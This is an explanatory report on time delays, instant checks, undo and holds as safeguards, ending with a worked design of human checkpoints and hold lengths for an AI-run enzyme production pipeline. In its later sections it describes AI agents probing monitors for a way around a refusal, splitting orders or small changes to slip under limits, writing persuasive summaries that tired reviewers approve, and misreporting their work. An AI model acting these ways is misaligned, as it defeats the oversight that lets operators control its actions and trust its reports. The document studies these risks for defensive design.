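| Live software | Weeks or months on disc; now seconds or minutes | The first customers to install it | Not installing the update | Often, but crashed machines may need repair by hand | Staged release, approval prompts, guards | Detailed accident reports, small tests of guards |
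| AI development | Many months per model, and shrinking | Staff and users of the current model | Holding back the next model | A company can withdraw a model, but its successors may keep the fault | Fixed waits, tests before release | Weak: forecasts and one shelved release |

### What the useful delays had in common

The cases support the four conditions from the first section. Someone has to be looking for errors, as doctors do when they reread an order. Nobody was doing this at Flixborough. The evidence also has to arrive in time. Ginkgo's first results were visibly erratic, but CrowdStrike's fault was on customers' computers for almost five months without causing a symptom.

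A delay catches an error only if someone can act during it. Citigroup's trader could, but Knight's staff hardly could, because they had no procedure for disconnecting the router. Stopping must also still make a difference, as it does for a DNA order until the supplier ships the tube.

Lack of time was rarely the main problem in these failures. Nypro had two months to reconsider its pipe, and Knight had an hour and a half to read its emails. A longer delay would have helped little in either case unless someone had used it to make these checks.

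### Thinking, new information and a second person

A decision that "needs more time" may need thought, new information or someone else's agreement, and a longer wait doesn't supply all of these.

Under *Early initiation of safety systems* (2024), guidance for inspectors from Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation, a reactor's safety systems should work for about 30 minutes without human action, which gives staff time to work out what has gone wrong and choose a response. The British half-hour starts when the operators learn of the problem, while the European regulators' version starts when the fault occurs. If an alarm takes ten minutes to sound, the European rule leaves only 20 minutes for thinking. Half an hour is a design assumption that engineers have to test for each plant, and it would not have been enough at Three Mile Island.

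Software developers often wait for information instead. Most programs include packages, which are code that other people publish and update. An attacker who steals a publisher's password can release a malicious version, and automatic tools may install it in thousands of projects before anyone notices. Many tools now offer a "cooldown", which ignores any version newer than, say, seven days. The developer uses the week to let somebody else find the problem, not to think about the new version. William Woodruff, who made the case for cooldowns in 2025, examined ten attacks. *Package managers need to cool down* (Nesbitt, 2026) reports that eight of them had less than a week to do damage.

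Other actions need a second person's approval, however long the first person thinks. In January 2018 an employee of Hawaii's emergency agency sent phones across the state a false warning of an incoming missile. Two months later, a column in MSDN Magazine (2018) on software that sends both drills and real warnings argued that asking the user to confirm never works, and that a colleague should have to agree to each alert instead. This check can still help if the colleague answers within seconds, because the benefit comes from a separate judgement. A DNA supplier can also provide that judgement when a customer means harm and would never cancel the order.

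### The case for protecting time

Nobody can design a check for an error they haven't imagined. People who want to preserve the delay itself argue that such errors are found only if somebody has time to look around. This is one attraction of Perrow's loosely coupled systems, where people can delay a step or do it another way. Some people apply the argument to AI as a whole. The AI company employees' letter of July 2026, quoted in Reece (2026), argued that society "may need the option to buy time to address emerging risks". Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the AI Futures Project wants to delay superintelligence until 2040 so that the world is ready for it.

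A good example is the attack on XZ Utils, a compression package that many versions of Linux use. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) recounts how the attacker won the maintainer's trust through a long campaign. In February 2024 the attacker added a hidden way to take over computers. About five weeks later Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found it while investigating why logging in took half a second longer than usual. Most Linux users were safe because the stable versions they used are slow to adopt new packages.

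But Freund was using a test version of Linux that had already adopted the package. If everyone had waited, he would have had nothing to notice. Paterson, in *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider*, objects to cooldowns in general because they work as long as other people install new versions first and get hacked. This is the best argument against valuing delay for its own sake, but it slightly overstates the problem, because security firms also scan packages that nobody has installed. Datadog's *Dependency cooldowns* explains that these scanners find only what they have rules for.

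Paterson would rather have the central registry hold every new version for a few days before anyone can install it. During that time, the registry could run scanners, publish the changes and notify the package's maintainers, giving them a reason to check the release. In most attacks the maintainers never authorised the release, so the notice alone might be enough to catch the attack. Debian, a version of Linux, already holds new packages for two to ten days before they reach its testing edition.

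Projects seem to choose the length of a cooldown without much evidence. Tanaka and colleagues studied 1,462 popular projects that use Dependabot, a tool that proposes package updates, and found that 135 had adopted its cooldown by April 2026. Seven days was by far the most common setting. Of 75 adoptions made purely for security, 43 followed a warning from an automatic checker. Nesbitt notes that one such checker flags any cooldown shorter than seven days, so some projects may have chosen seven days just to clear the warning. No one has yet studied how many attacks the setting has stopped.

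### The case for an instant check

If a delay is useful only because someone checks the action during it, a good automatic check should work better than a delay. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports evidence for this. The company paid 1,053 professional testers to work with its coding agent without telling them what it was measuring. In each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected 13.6% of these commands, while an AI classifier blocked 89% of them. The classifier blocked 800 that testers had approved, and testers rejected six that the classifier had missed. Testers also rejected fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% early in the session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

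Anthropic was testing its own product, and people working on somebody else's code have little to lose. Even if they were four times as careful with their own code, they would catch only about 54%. A more serious limitation is that a clearly dangerous command is the kind of error designers can anticipate.

There is little evidence that approval by committee prevents failures either. FCA's *Implementing Technology Change* (2021) covers more than a million changes that British financial firms made to their systems in 2019. The boards that reviewed major changes approved over 90% of them, and some boards rejected none all year. The high approval rate doesn't prove the boards were useless, because only 3.8% of the major changes led to an incident, so even a board with perfect foresight would have approved most of them. DORA, a Google research programme on software delivery, provides better evidence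 in *Streamlining change approval*, which found no evidence that formal approval by outsiders lowers the failure rate.

The CrowdStrike outage is the best counterexample. The company's automatic checker approved the faulty file because both relied on the same wrong definition. A check can repeat its designers' mistakes however fast or slow it runs. Nuclear engineers try to avoid this by using several sensors, so that a reactor still shuts down if one is badly calibrated. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Energy Activist Toolkit #11* points out that this assumes the others aren't badly calibrated too.

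### The case for undo

Raskin, in *Never Use a Warning When you Mean Undo*, and Platt, in *To Confirm is Useless, to Undo Divine*, argue that software should let people reverse an action afterwards instead of asking them to confirm it first, because people click through warnings by habit. The best argument for this is that people often notice a mistake when they see its result. Undo also adds almost no work when the action was right.

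Most actions that AI agents take may be reversible. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), an AI model classified nearly a million agent actions and labeled only 0.8% as irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. The model was given each action separately, so it may have missed lasting consequences. A changed price is easy to correct, for example, but the sales made at that price may not be. If the figure is roughly right, about eight in every 1,000 actions can't be undone, which is few enough for a person to review before they take effect.

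Hawaii's missile alert belongs to that small group. The agency sent a correction after 38 minutes, during which many people believed they were about to die. Undo moves the delay to after the action, but someone still has to notice the error before a deadline, such as the day a database permanently erases its deleted records.

Much of the disagreement arises because each side has different errors in mind. When somebody can describe an error in advance, an instant check can catch it without the wait, and usually more reliably. When nobody can, but the action is reversible, work can continue and people can undo the action if they find an error. A delay before the action is hardest to replace when an error is both unforeseen and irreversible, and even then it helps only if somebody is examining the decision during that time.

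### What waiting costs

A delay holds up the right actions along with the wrong ones. If 1% of actions are wrong and the delay catches half of those, it holds up 200 actions for each one it stops. Any of the others might be a sale, a repair or a treatment that somebody needed. Delaying that many actions is worthwhile to prevent an explosion, but probably not to prevent a misprinted label.

In some emergencies, acting quickly is the safe choice. When a reactor fault could become dangerous within about 30 minutes, the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) expects the safety system to start automatically. Staff should be able to start it themselves but not to cancel it when it is acting correctly. The fast response gives them half an hour to think. This works because engineers have designed a safe state for the reactor to enter, whereas a child in shock has no safe state in which to wait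 for a drug.

Security patches are urgent because attackers can study a published patch to find the flaw it fixes. CISA (2026), the US government's cybersecurity agency, warns that AI may give defenders even less time. In June it ordered federal agencies to fix the most dangerous flaws within three days, and gave them until 7 December 2026 to adopt that timetable. CyberScoop reports that at one large agency, only 1% of flaws were that urgent, and 60% could wait until the next system upgrade. Sorting flaws by urgency lets the agency fix the most dangerous ones quickly and keep the delay for the rest.

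Dependabot exempts security fixes from its cooldown because waiting seven days would mean missing a three-day deadline. An exemption like this is safe only if someone other than the publisher decides what counts as a security fix. Otherwise an attacker could avoid the cooldown by describing a malicious release as a security fix.

Emergency changes at the British financial firms skipped or shortened some of the usual checks, yet 1.5% of them caused a new incident, about the same as the 1.6% for all changes. The FCA suggests that staff may have been more careful, or may not have opened a new incident when one was already open for the same problem. Some firms classed almost 20% of their changes as emergencies, compared with 3% to 5% overall. Firms with older systems seemed to have more emergencies, which may partly explain the high rates. Staff may also have learned that they can get a change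 through faster by calling it an emergency.

People who use coding agents avoid checks more openly. By Anthropic's figures, a quarter of interactive sessions with its coding agent start with the approval prompts turned off. Avoidance can make a strict check stop fewer errors than a lenient one. If a strict check catches 60% of the errors in the work it covers, but half the work bypasses it, it stops 30% of all errors. A lenient check that catches 40% but covers 90% of the work stops 36%.

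Checks can also make people overconfident. Most of the board members who answered the FCA's questionnaire were confident that their firms could change their technology without incident, although changes at the reviewed firms had caused more than 13,000 incidents in 2019. Perrow argued that precautions can also create new kinds of accident by making a system more complicated. At Chernobyl, tests of a new safety system helped cause the meltdown.

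### The errors nobody wrote down

Mistakes caught in time usually leave no record, so people see the value of a lost delay only when an error gets through. They may then overestimate that value, because any pause the organisation has removed can look as if it would have prevented the accident.

The best remedy so far is the hospital log of cancelled orders. Spector and colleagues describe a program that searches the log every half-hour so that researchers can phone the doctor while the doctor's memory is fresh. Of the orders cancelled within 12 hours at their hospitals, more than half were cancelled in the first 30 minutes. A hospital could use such a log to estimate how many errors it would stop catching if it shortened the delay.

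Brokers and DNA suppliers could study cancelled orders in the same way, and package registries could compare when they published malicious versions with when they withdrew them. These records would still leave out errors that nobody found. Woodruff's ten attacks, for example, were all discovered, so a catch rate based on them would be too high.

Near-miss reports can include how the person noticed the error, which a log leaves out. NASA has collected confidential reports from American pilots and air traffic controllers since 1976. The number of reports depends on how willing people are to write them, so it is a poor measure of how often near misses happen.

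The easiest time to collect this information is before automating. For a few months, an organisation could record every action that someone withdrew or changed during the delay, how long they took to notice the error, and how they spotted it. If a clerk caught most errors by knowing what regular customers usually order, a program could make the same comparison immediately. If nobody caught an error in 1,000 actions, the organisation would have some evidence that it could safely remove the delay. But the true rate of catches could still be as high as about 0.3%, which is tolerable when ordering Easter eggs but not when handling hot cyclohexane.

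## Designing checkpoints for a closed-loop AI pipeline

Suppose a company that makes enzymes for laundry detergent has kept such a record and is ready to automate the work of improving them with an AI system. The system designs a new version of an enzyme, orders DNA and chemicals, has robots make and test the enzyme, reads the results, and proposes new settings for the production line. It takes about 300 actions a day. The enzymes are harmless, so the main dangers are spoiled product, wasted money and equipment accidents.

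### Finding the points of no return

The company first lists each kind of action and the moment after which nobody can prevent its effect.

| Stage | Typical action | Point of no return |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Write a new enzyme sequence | None, because it is only a file |
| Ordering | Buy DNA or chemicals | The supplier starts work or ships the goods |
| Robot runs | Mix and heat samples | The robot dispenses the liquid |
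| Reading results | Record which enzyme worked best | The next round starts from that result |
| Production | Change a tank's temperature or acidity | The tank runs at the new setting, and later the batch goes to customers |

The company puts a check between reading a result and using it, because correcting a wrong result doesn't undo the experiments the system has already based on it. Reading results is the stage the company is most likely to leave off the list, since anyone can correct a database entry.

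Production has two points of no return, and the second can cost far more than the first. If someone notices a bad setting while the batch is still in the tank, the company loses the batch. If no one notices until after delivery, the company may have to recall detergent from many customers.

### Sorting actions by what they could cost

The company then groups the actions by the largest loss that one mistake could plausibly cause and by whether anyone could undo it.

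| Kind of action | Number a day | Possible loss | Can anyone undo it? | Main safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design, searching and analysis | 220 | Under $100 | Yes | Saved earlier versions |
| Robot runs with an approved method | 55 | $2,000 | No, but the robots can repeat the run | Hard limits, automatic halt |
| Routine orders | 20 | $5,000 | Until the supplier ships | Spending limits |
| New chemicals or new methods | 4 | $500,000 | Rarely | Human approval |
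| Changes to production settings | 1 | $5 million | Only before delivery | Staged release, hold, automatic halt |

Nearly three-quarters of the actions need hardly any protection, and five a day account for most of the risk. Sorting actions by type of tool would hide this, because the same ordering tool can buy another bottle of salt solution or a flammable solvent that the site has never stored.

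A fixed program should decide which of the AI system's actions need approval, using a list that people have approved. If the AI system sorted its own actions, it could mistake a new solvent for a routine purchase and skip the approval. Chemical plants have the same problem when a supervisor wrongly treats a new pipe as routine plumbing.

### Choosing the safeguards

Each safeguard catches some errors and misses others, so the most dangerous actions need more than one.

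| Safeguard | Use in this pipeline | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard limit | The tank's controller refuses temperatures outside 30–40°C | Any value outside the range | Wrong values inside it, and bad combinations |
| Hold | A production change waits some hours | Errors that someone notices in time | Errors that look normal, or that nobody looks for |
| Human approval | A chemist must agree to a new solvent | Plans that make no sense in context | Errors that the paperwork doesn't show |
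| Staged release | One tank of ten gets the new setting first | Unforeseen faults that show up in the trial | Slow faults, and those that need all ten tanks |
| Automatic halt | Feeding stops if acidity drifts too far | Fast changes that a sensor can measure | Faults without a sensor |

Kim, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World*, make a similar case for robots. A filter on a robot's movements can prevent a collision but can't detect that handing someone a knife is dangerous in a particular situation. Detecting that might be possible with a program that judges plans, but such a program is too slow to prevent collisions. They therefore propose one gate for plans and another for physical commands, both outside the AI model so that the model can't bypass them. They argue for this design without an experiment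 to show how much the two gates would help.

In the enzyme plant, the temperature limit belongs in the tank's own controller, where it still works if the AI system or the program that sorts its actions fails.

The company should also plan for what happens after a refusal. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) points out that monitors that block actions generally do so one at a time, so an agent can keep looking for a way around them. If the controller refuses 41°C, the system might try 40°C with more acid. The company could pause the whole task after, say, three refusals and call an engineer.

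A second AI model could also examine each irreversible action. In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) tested this in a simulated back office for an online shop, where AI agents issued refunds, cancelled orders and corrected stock records. Before each irreversible step, a supervising model saw the work so far and could replace the next action, but only once per task. The test included 62 tasks that the agent would have failed without intervention and 25 that it would have completed successfully.

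The five supervisors stepped in on 59 to 62 of the 62 failing tasks, but raised the success rate on those tasks by only 31 to 46 percentage points. They also interrupted one to eight of the 25 successful tasks. The weakest supervisor, GPT-6.1 Sol, was among the best at explaining failures afterward. During the task, it tended to step in early and make the agent read a document, but the agent could still make the same mistake after reading it.

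These results suggest using the second model to call a person, who can work out what is wrong. False alarms would be a drawback, since most tasks in the enzyme plant go well. If the plant ran 20 successful tasks a day, the experiment's rates would mean roughly one to six false alarms a day. The experiment's agents were also deliberately small models that repeatedly failed the same task, and a stronger system's rarer mistakes may be harder to spot.

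### How long a hold should last

A longer hold catches more errors but also delays every good change. Let *p* be the chance that a change is wrong, *L* the loss if a wrong change takes effect, and *c* the cost of waiting for an hour. As in the first section, *f* is the share of errors that people can notice in time, and τ is the average time they take to notice one. With a hold of *D* hours, the expected cost of a change is

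cost = pL × [1 − f(1 − e^(−D/τ))] + cD

The first part is the expected loss from errors that get through, and the second is the cost of waiting. Each extra hour of waiting costs *c*. It also reduces the expected loss, but by less and less. The best moment to end the hold is when the two rates are equal:

(pfL/τ) × e^(−D/τ) = c

Solving this for *D* gives

best hold = τ × ln(pfL/(cτ))

If *pfL* is less than *cτ*, even the first minute of waiting costs more than it saves, so the company shouldn't use a hold.

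For a change to all ten tanks, suppose *p* is 0.001, *f* is 0.6, *L* is $5 million, τ is 2 hours and *c* is $200. Then *pfL* is $3,000 and *cτ* is $400. Their ratio is 7.5, whose natural logarithm is about 2, so the best hold is about 4 hours. It catches about 52% of errors and reduces the expected loss from $5,000 to $2,400 per change. Waiting costs about $800, so the company gains about $1,800 each time.

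If the company tries the new setting in one tank first, *L* is only about $500,000. *pfL* then falls to $300 and no hold is worth its cost, so the company can start the trial at once and save the hold for the step from one tank to ten. If the trial reveals 80% of errors, *p* drops to 0.0002 for that later step, and the best hold is about 50 minutes. It may be even shorter, because the errors the trial misses are probably harder to notice.

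The company won't know *L* or *p* exactly, but moderate mistakes matter little because the hold depends on their logarithms. Doubling *L* adds only 1.4 hours to the hold. If the company guessed that *L* was $2.5 million when it was actually $5 million, it would hold for 2.6 hours instead of 4 and lose about $120 per change.

Misjudging rare disasters matters more. Suppose an error costs $500,000 nine times out of ten and $45.5 million the tenth time. The average loss is $5 million, which justifies a four-hour hold, although the most likely loss would justify none. A company that plans for the typical error will not wait long enough. It can underestimate *p* in the same way. After 1,000 changes without an error, the error rate could still be 0.3%, which would call for a hold of about 6 hours.

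The chance of an error may also vary from day to day. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (2026) describes a coding agent that tried to open a file in the wrong location, although it had found the correct one. The agent later reported that a piece of setup was missing, although it had read the code containing it. The paper raises the question of whether a supervisor who sees the first mistake should check the later work more closely. If one error makes another more likely, the company should lengthen its holds for a while after finding an error.

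The time to notice has a less obvious effect. The table keeps the other values from the $5 million example.

| Average time to notice (τ) | Best hold | Errors caught | Net gain per change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 1.7 hours | 58% | $2,560 |
| 2 hours | 4.0 hours | 52% | $1,790 |
| 6 hours | 5.5 hours | 36% | $700 |
| 12 hours | 2.7 hours | 12% | $60 |
| 15 hours or more | None | 0% | $0 |

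When people are slow to notice errors, a longer hold helps at first, but eventually the added delay does more harm than good. The process becomes both faster and safer if the engineer can notice an error in 30 minutes instead of 2 hours. One way to help is to plot the proposed setting next to the last 50 that worked.

The company can also reduce the cost of waiting. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) suggests pausing only the actions that depend on the held one, and rechecking them against current data before they proceed. While a production change waits, the system can continue designing enzymes and running unrelated tests. If this reduces *c* from $200 to $50 an hour, the best hold for the $5 million change rises to 6.8 hours, and a 2.2-hour hold is worthwhile even for the $500,000 change.

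The company should lengthen the hold by the time it takes to cancel a change. The formula gives the same weight to a single loss of $5 million as to a thousand losses of $5,000, which is wrong for a company that the larger loss would bankrupt. It also isn't a sensible way to decide how much risk of killing someone is acceptable. The controller should reject any setting that could burst a tank.

### How much people can review

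If people spent ten minutes reviewing each of the 300 actions, they would need 50 hours a day, more than six full-time jobs. Reviewing 5% of the actions, or 15, would take them 2.5 hours. Five of the 15 are the new chemicals, new methods and production changes. Software could choose another five that look unusual, and the last five could be a random sample, to find out what the software overlooks.

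Whether 5% is enough depends on more than the AI system's accuracy. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports on two AI systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, one needed people to review 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%. At those rates, the enzyme company would need about 20 hours of review a day with the first system or 15 with the second, so it should measure how much review each system needs before choosing one.

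Fifteen reviews a day is also only an average. If a faulty sensor causes 60 flags in an hour, they create ten hours of work, and a four-hour hold on the last one will run out before anyone opens it. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* warns about such surges, because agents can keep working at full speed while people catch up. The company could stop the system from starting new physical actions whenever more than 12 reviews are waiting, which is two hours of work for one person.

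If another AI model clears some of the flags, the same paper recommends reporting them separately from the ones people reviewed. Otherwise the company might believe its engineers are keeping up when they haven't seen most of the cases.

### Planted errors and drills

At an error rate of one in 1,000, the reviewers would meet a real error about once every 67 days, so the company would need years to measure their catch rate from real errors alone. It can instead put deliberate mistakes into the queue and count how many the reviewers catch. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) recommend such "canaries" and suggest that a missed one could trigger a break, a change of task or retraining.

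The planted errors should resemble real ones, such as a temperature copied from the wrong experiment or a quantity in the wrong unit. Each needs a hidden label that makes the tank's controller reject the error, so that it does no damage if a reviewer approves it.

Suppose the company plants two errors a week. After 25 weeks, reviewers have caught 26 of 50, or 52%. With so few trials, the true rate could be between about 38% and 66%, so the test can reveal a collapse but not a small decline. The company can estimate τ from the times at which reviewers caught the errors. To estimate *f*, it has to leave some planted errors in the queue for much longer than the normal hold and count how many of those errors people ever notice.

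This probably overstates how well reviewers do with real errors. They see mistakes more often than they otherwise would and know that some are tests, which may keep them alert. That side effect is useful, but it will fade if the planted errors are easy to recognise.

Planted errors don't test the equipment, so the company also needs drills. It could press the emergency stop at 3 a.m. and time how long the robots take to reach a safe position, or disconnect a sensor and see whether feeding stops. It could also let a hold run out while the reviewer is away, to check that the system doesn't go ahead.

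The company should decide in advance which results would change a hold, as drug makers do when they agree on a pass mark with the FDA before testing. If tests show that the average time to notice a problem has fallen from 2 hours to 1, the company has a good reason to shorten the hold, because the best hold falls from 4 hours to 2.7 and the catch rate rises slightly to 56%.

A fall in *f* also shortens the best hold. If reviewers can notice only 30% of errors instead of 60%, the formula gives 2.6 hours, because waiting for them is less worthwhile. A company that relied only on the formula would therefore give reviewers less time when reviews were failing. It should instead stop automatic production changes until it has fixed the reviews. Until then, a longer hold makes sense if the tests show that people are finding errors just after the current hold ends.

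### How the checkpoints can fail

Reviewers may see only the AI system's own account of its work. A summary might describe a change as "a small adjustment, supported by trial 14" without mentioning that trial 14 used a one-litre flask. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated a coding agent's plan as a reliable guide to what the agent would do. They recommend comparing summaries with the raw record of actions, and having reviewers write down their own view before they see the agent's recommendation. In the enzyme plant, the engineer could see the old setting, the new setting and the test data before the explanation.

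The problem may get worse if the company uses approvals to train the system. Tired reviewers tend to approve confident, easy-to-read summaries, so the system could learn to write more of them. Mitchell and colleagues describe this as a risk but have not measured it. The company can avoid this risk by not counting an approval as proof that the action was right.

A hold can also expire before anyone has looked at the change. The simplest remedy is to start the hold only when a named person opens the proposal, and to cancel the change if nobody opens it within a day. That person may still open the proposal without reviewing it. Mitchell and colleagues suggest watching for review times that fall while the approval rate stays the same, and for reviewers who stop asking for more information when the stakes rise. They acknowledge that this is workplace surveillance, and that people may try to improve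 the measurement instead of the review. Reporting results for the team as a whole would reduce both problems.

Limits on single actions are easy to get around, even by accident. If orders under $5,000 need no approval, the system may place ten orders of $4,900 because it has learned that small orders go through faster. If a temperature change of up to half a degree needs no hold, 12 such changes can add up to six degrees. The company should also limit total spending per week and how far the temperature can move from the last setting a person approved.

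People will also ask to skip the hold when an order is late. Sometimes they will be right, so there should be a quick way to grant a waiver. The researchers in Toronto learned this when they had to edit a database to change their own limit. But if the company waives 30% of its holds, the share of errors it catches drops from 52% to 36%. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that reviewers shouldn't benefit from the work they approve, so the production manager could ask for a waiver, but someone who isn't responsible for that week's output would grant it. The company would also count waivers every month.

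### What the law and safety standards require

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, as given on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires that the people overseeing a high-risk AI system be able to understand its limits, watch for anomalies, interpret its output and override it. The stop button or its equivalent must bring the system "to a halt in a safe state". Cutting the power to the enzyme plant might not meet that requirement, because a tank of living cells may still need cooling.

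The article requires companies to help overseers remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output, but it doesn't set a waiting period or a minimum catch rate. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that this duty is hard to enforce and that the Act doesn't adequately address how bad design and working conditions cause the bias. A record of whether overseers caught planted errors would be better evidence of effective oversight than a training certificate.

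These rules do not apply yet. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. A high-risk system already in use by then is generally exempt until its design changes significantly, though public authorities must comply by August 2030.

The pipeline might never count as high-risk. An enzyme factory doesn't obviously fit any use in Annex III, so the main question is whether the AI system is a "safety component" of a product. Under the amended Article 6, which the European Union published in July, a system used only to improve performance isn't a safety component unless its failure would endanger health and safety. The system might qualify if a bad setting could burst a tank, but the company has a good argument that it doesn't if a separate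 valve always prevents that.

*Digital Omnibus on AI*, from the German occupational safety body KAN, describes the late and contentious decision to put the AI requirements for machinery solely in the EU's Machinery Regulation. Article 14 won't apply to machinery directly, but the Commission has to write requirements that reflect it, and these must apply by 2 August 2028.

Functional-safety standards, which engineers use to design systems such as automatic shutdowns, have stricter numerical requirements. *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*, from HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, covers alarms that a person has to act on. A company can credit an ordinary alarm of this kind with reducing a risk by a factor of up to ten. To claim more, the company has to treat the alarm and the operator's response as a full safety system. According to *Safety Related Alarm*, from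 the industry association EEMUA, that system must meet at least SIL 1, the lowest safety integrity level, with the operator's mistakes included in the calculation.

HSE gives one failure in ten as a typical figure for an operator who has to act, and one in a hundred as the best. The four-hour hold does much worse, letting 48% of errors through, so it only about halves the risk. Even an endless hold would reduce the risk by a factor of only 2.5, because people can't notice 40% of the errors. The comparison is a little unfair, since an alarm alerts the operator to a problem, while the engineer reviewing a held change has to find it. But it shows why the company shouldn't rely on a hold to prevent an explosion.

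A closed-loop AI pipeline needs a simple safeguard that works independently of the AI system, such as a pressure relief valve. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024) covers the use of non-AI safety functions to protect equipment that an AI system controls. It is a technical report that offers guidance, not binding requirements. More detailed guidance is being developed, but the part with worked examples, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, was still a committee draft when its comment period closed in April 2026.
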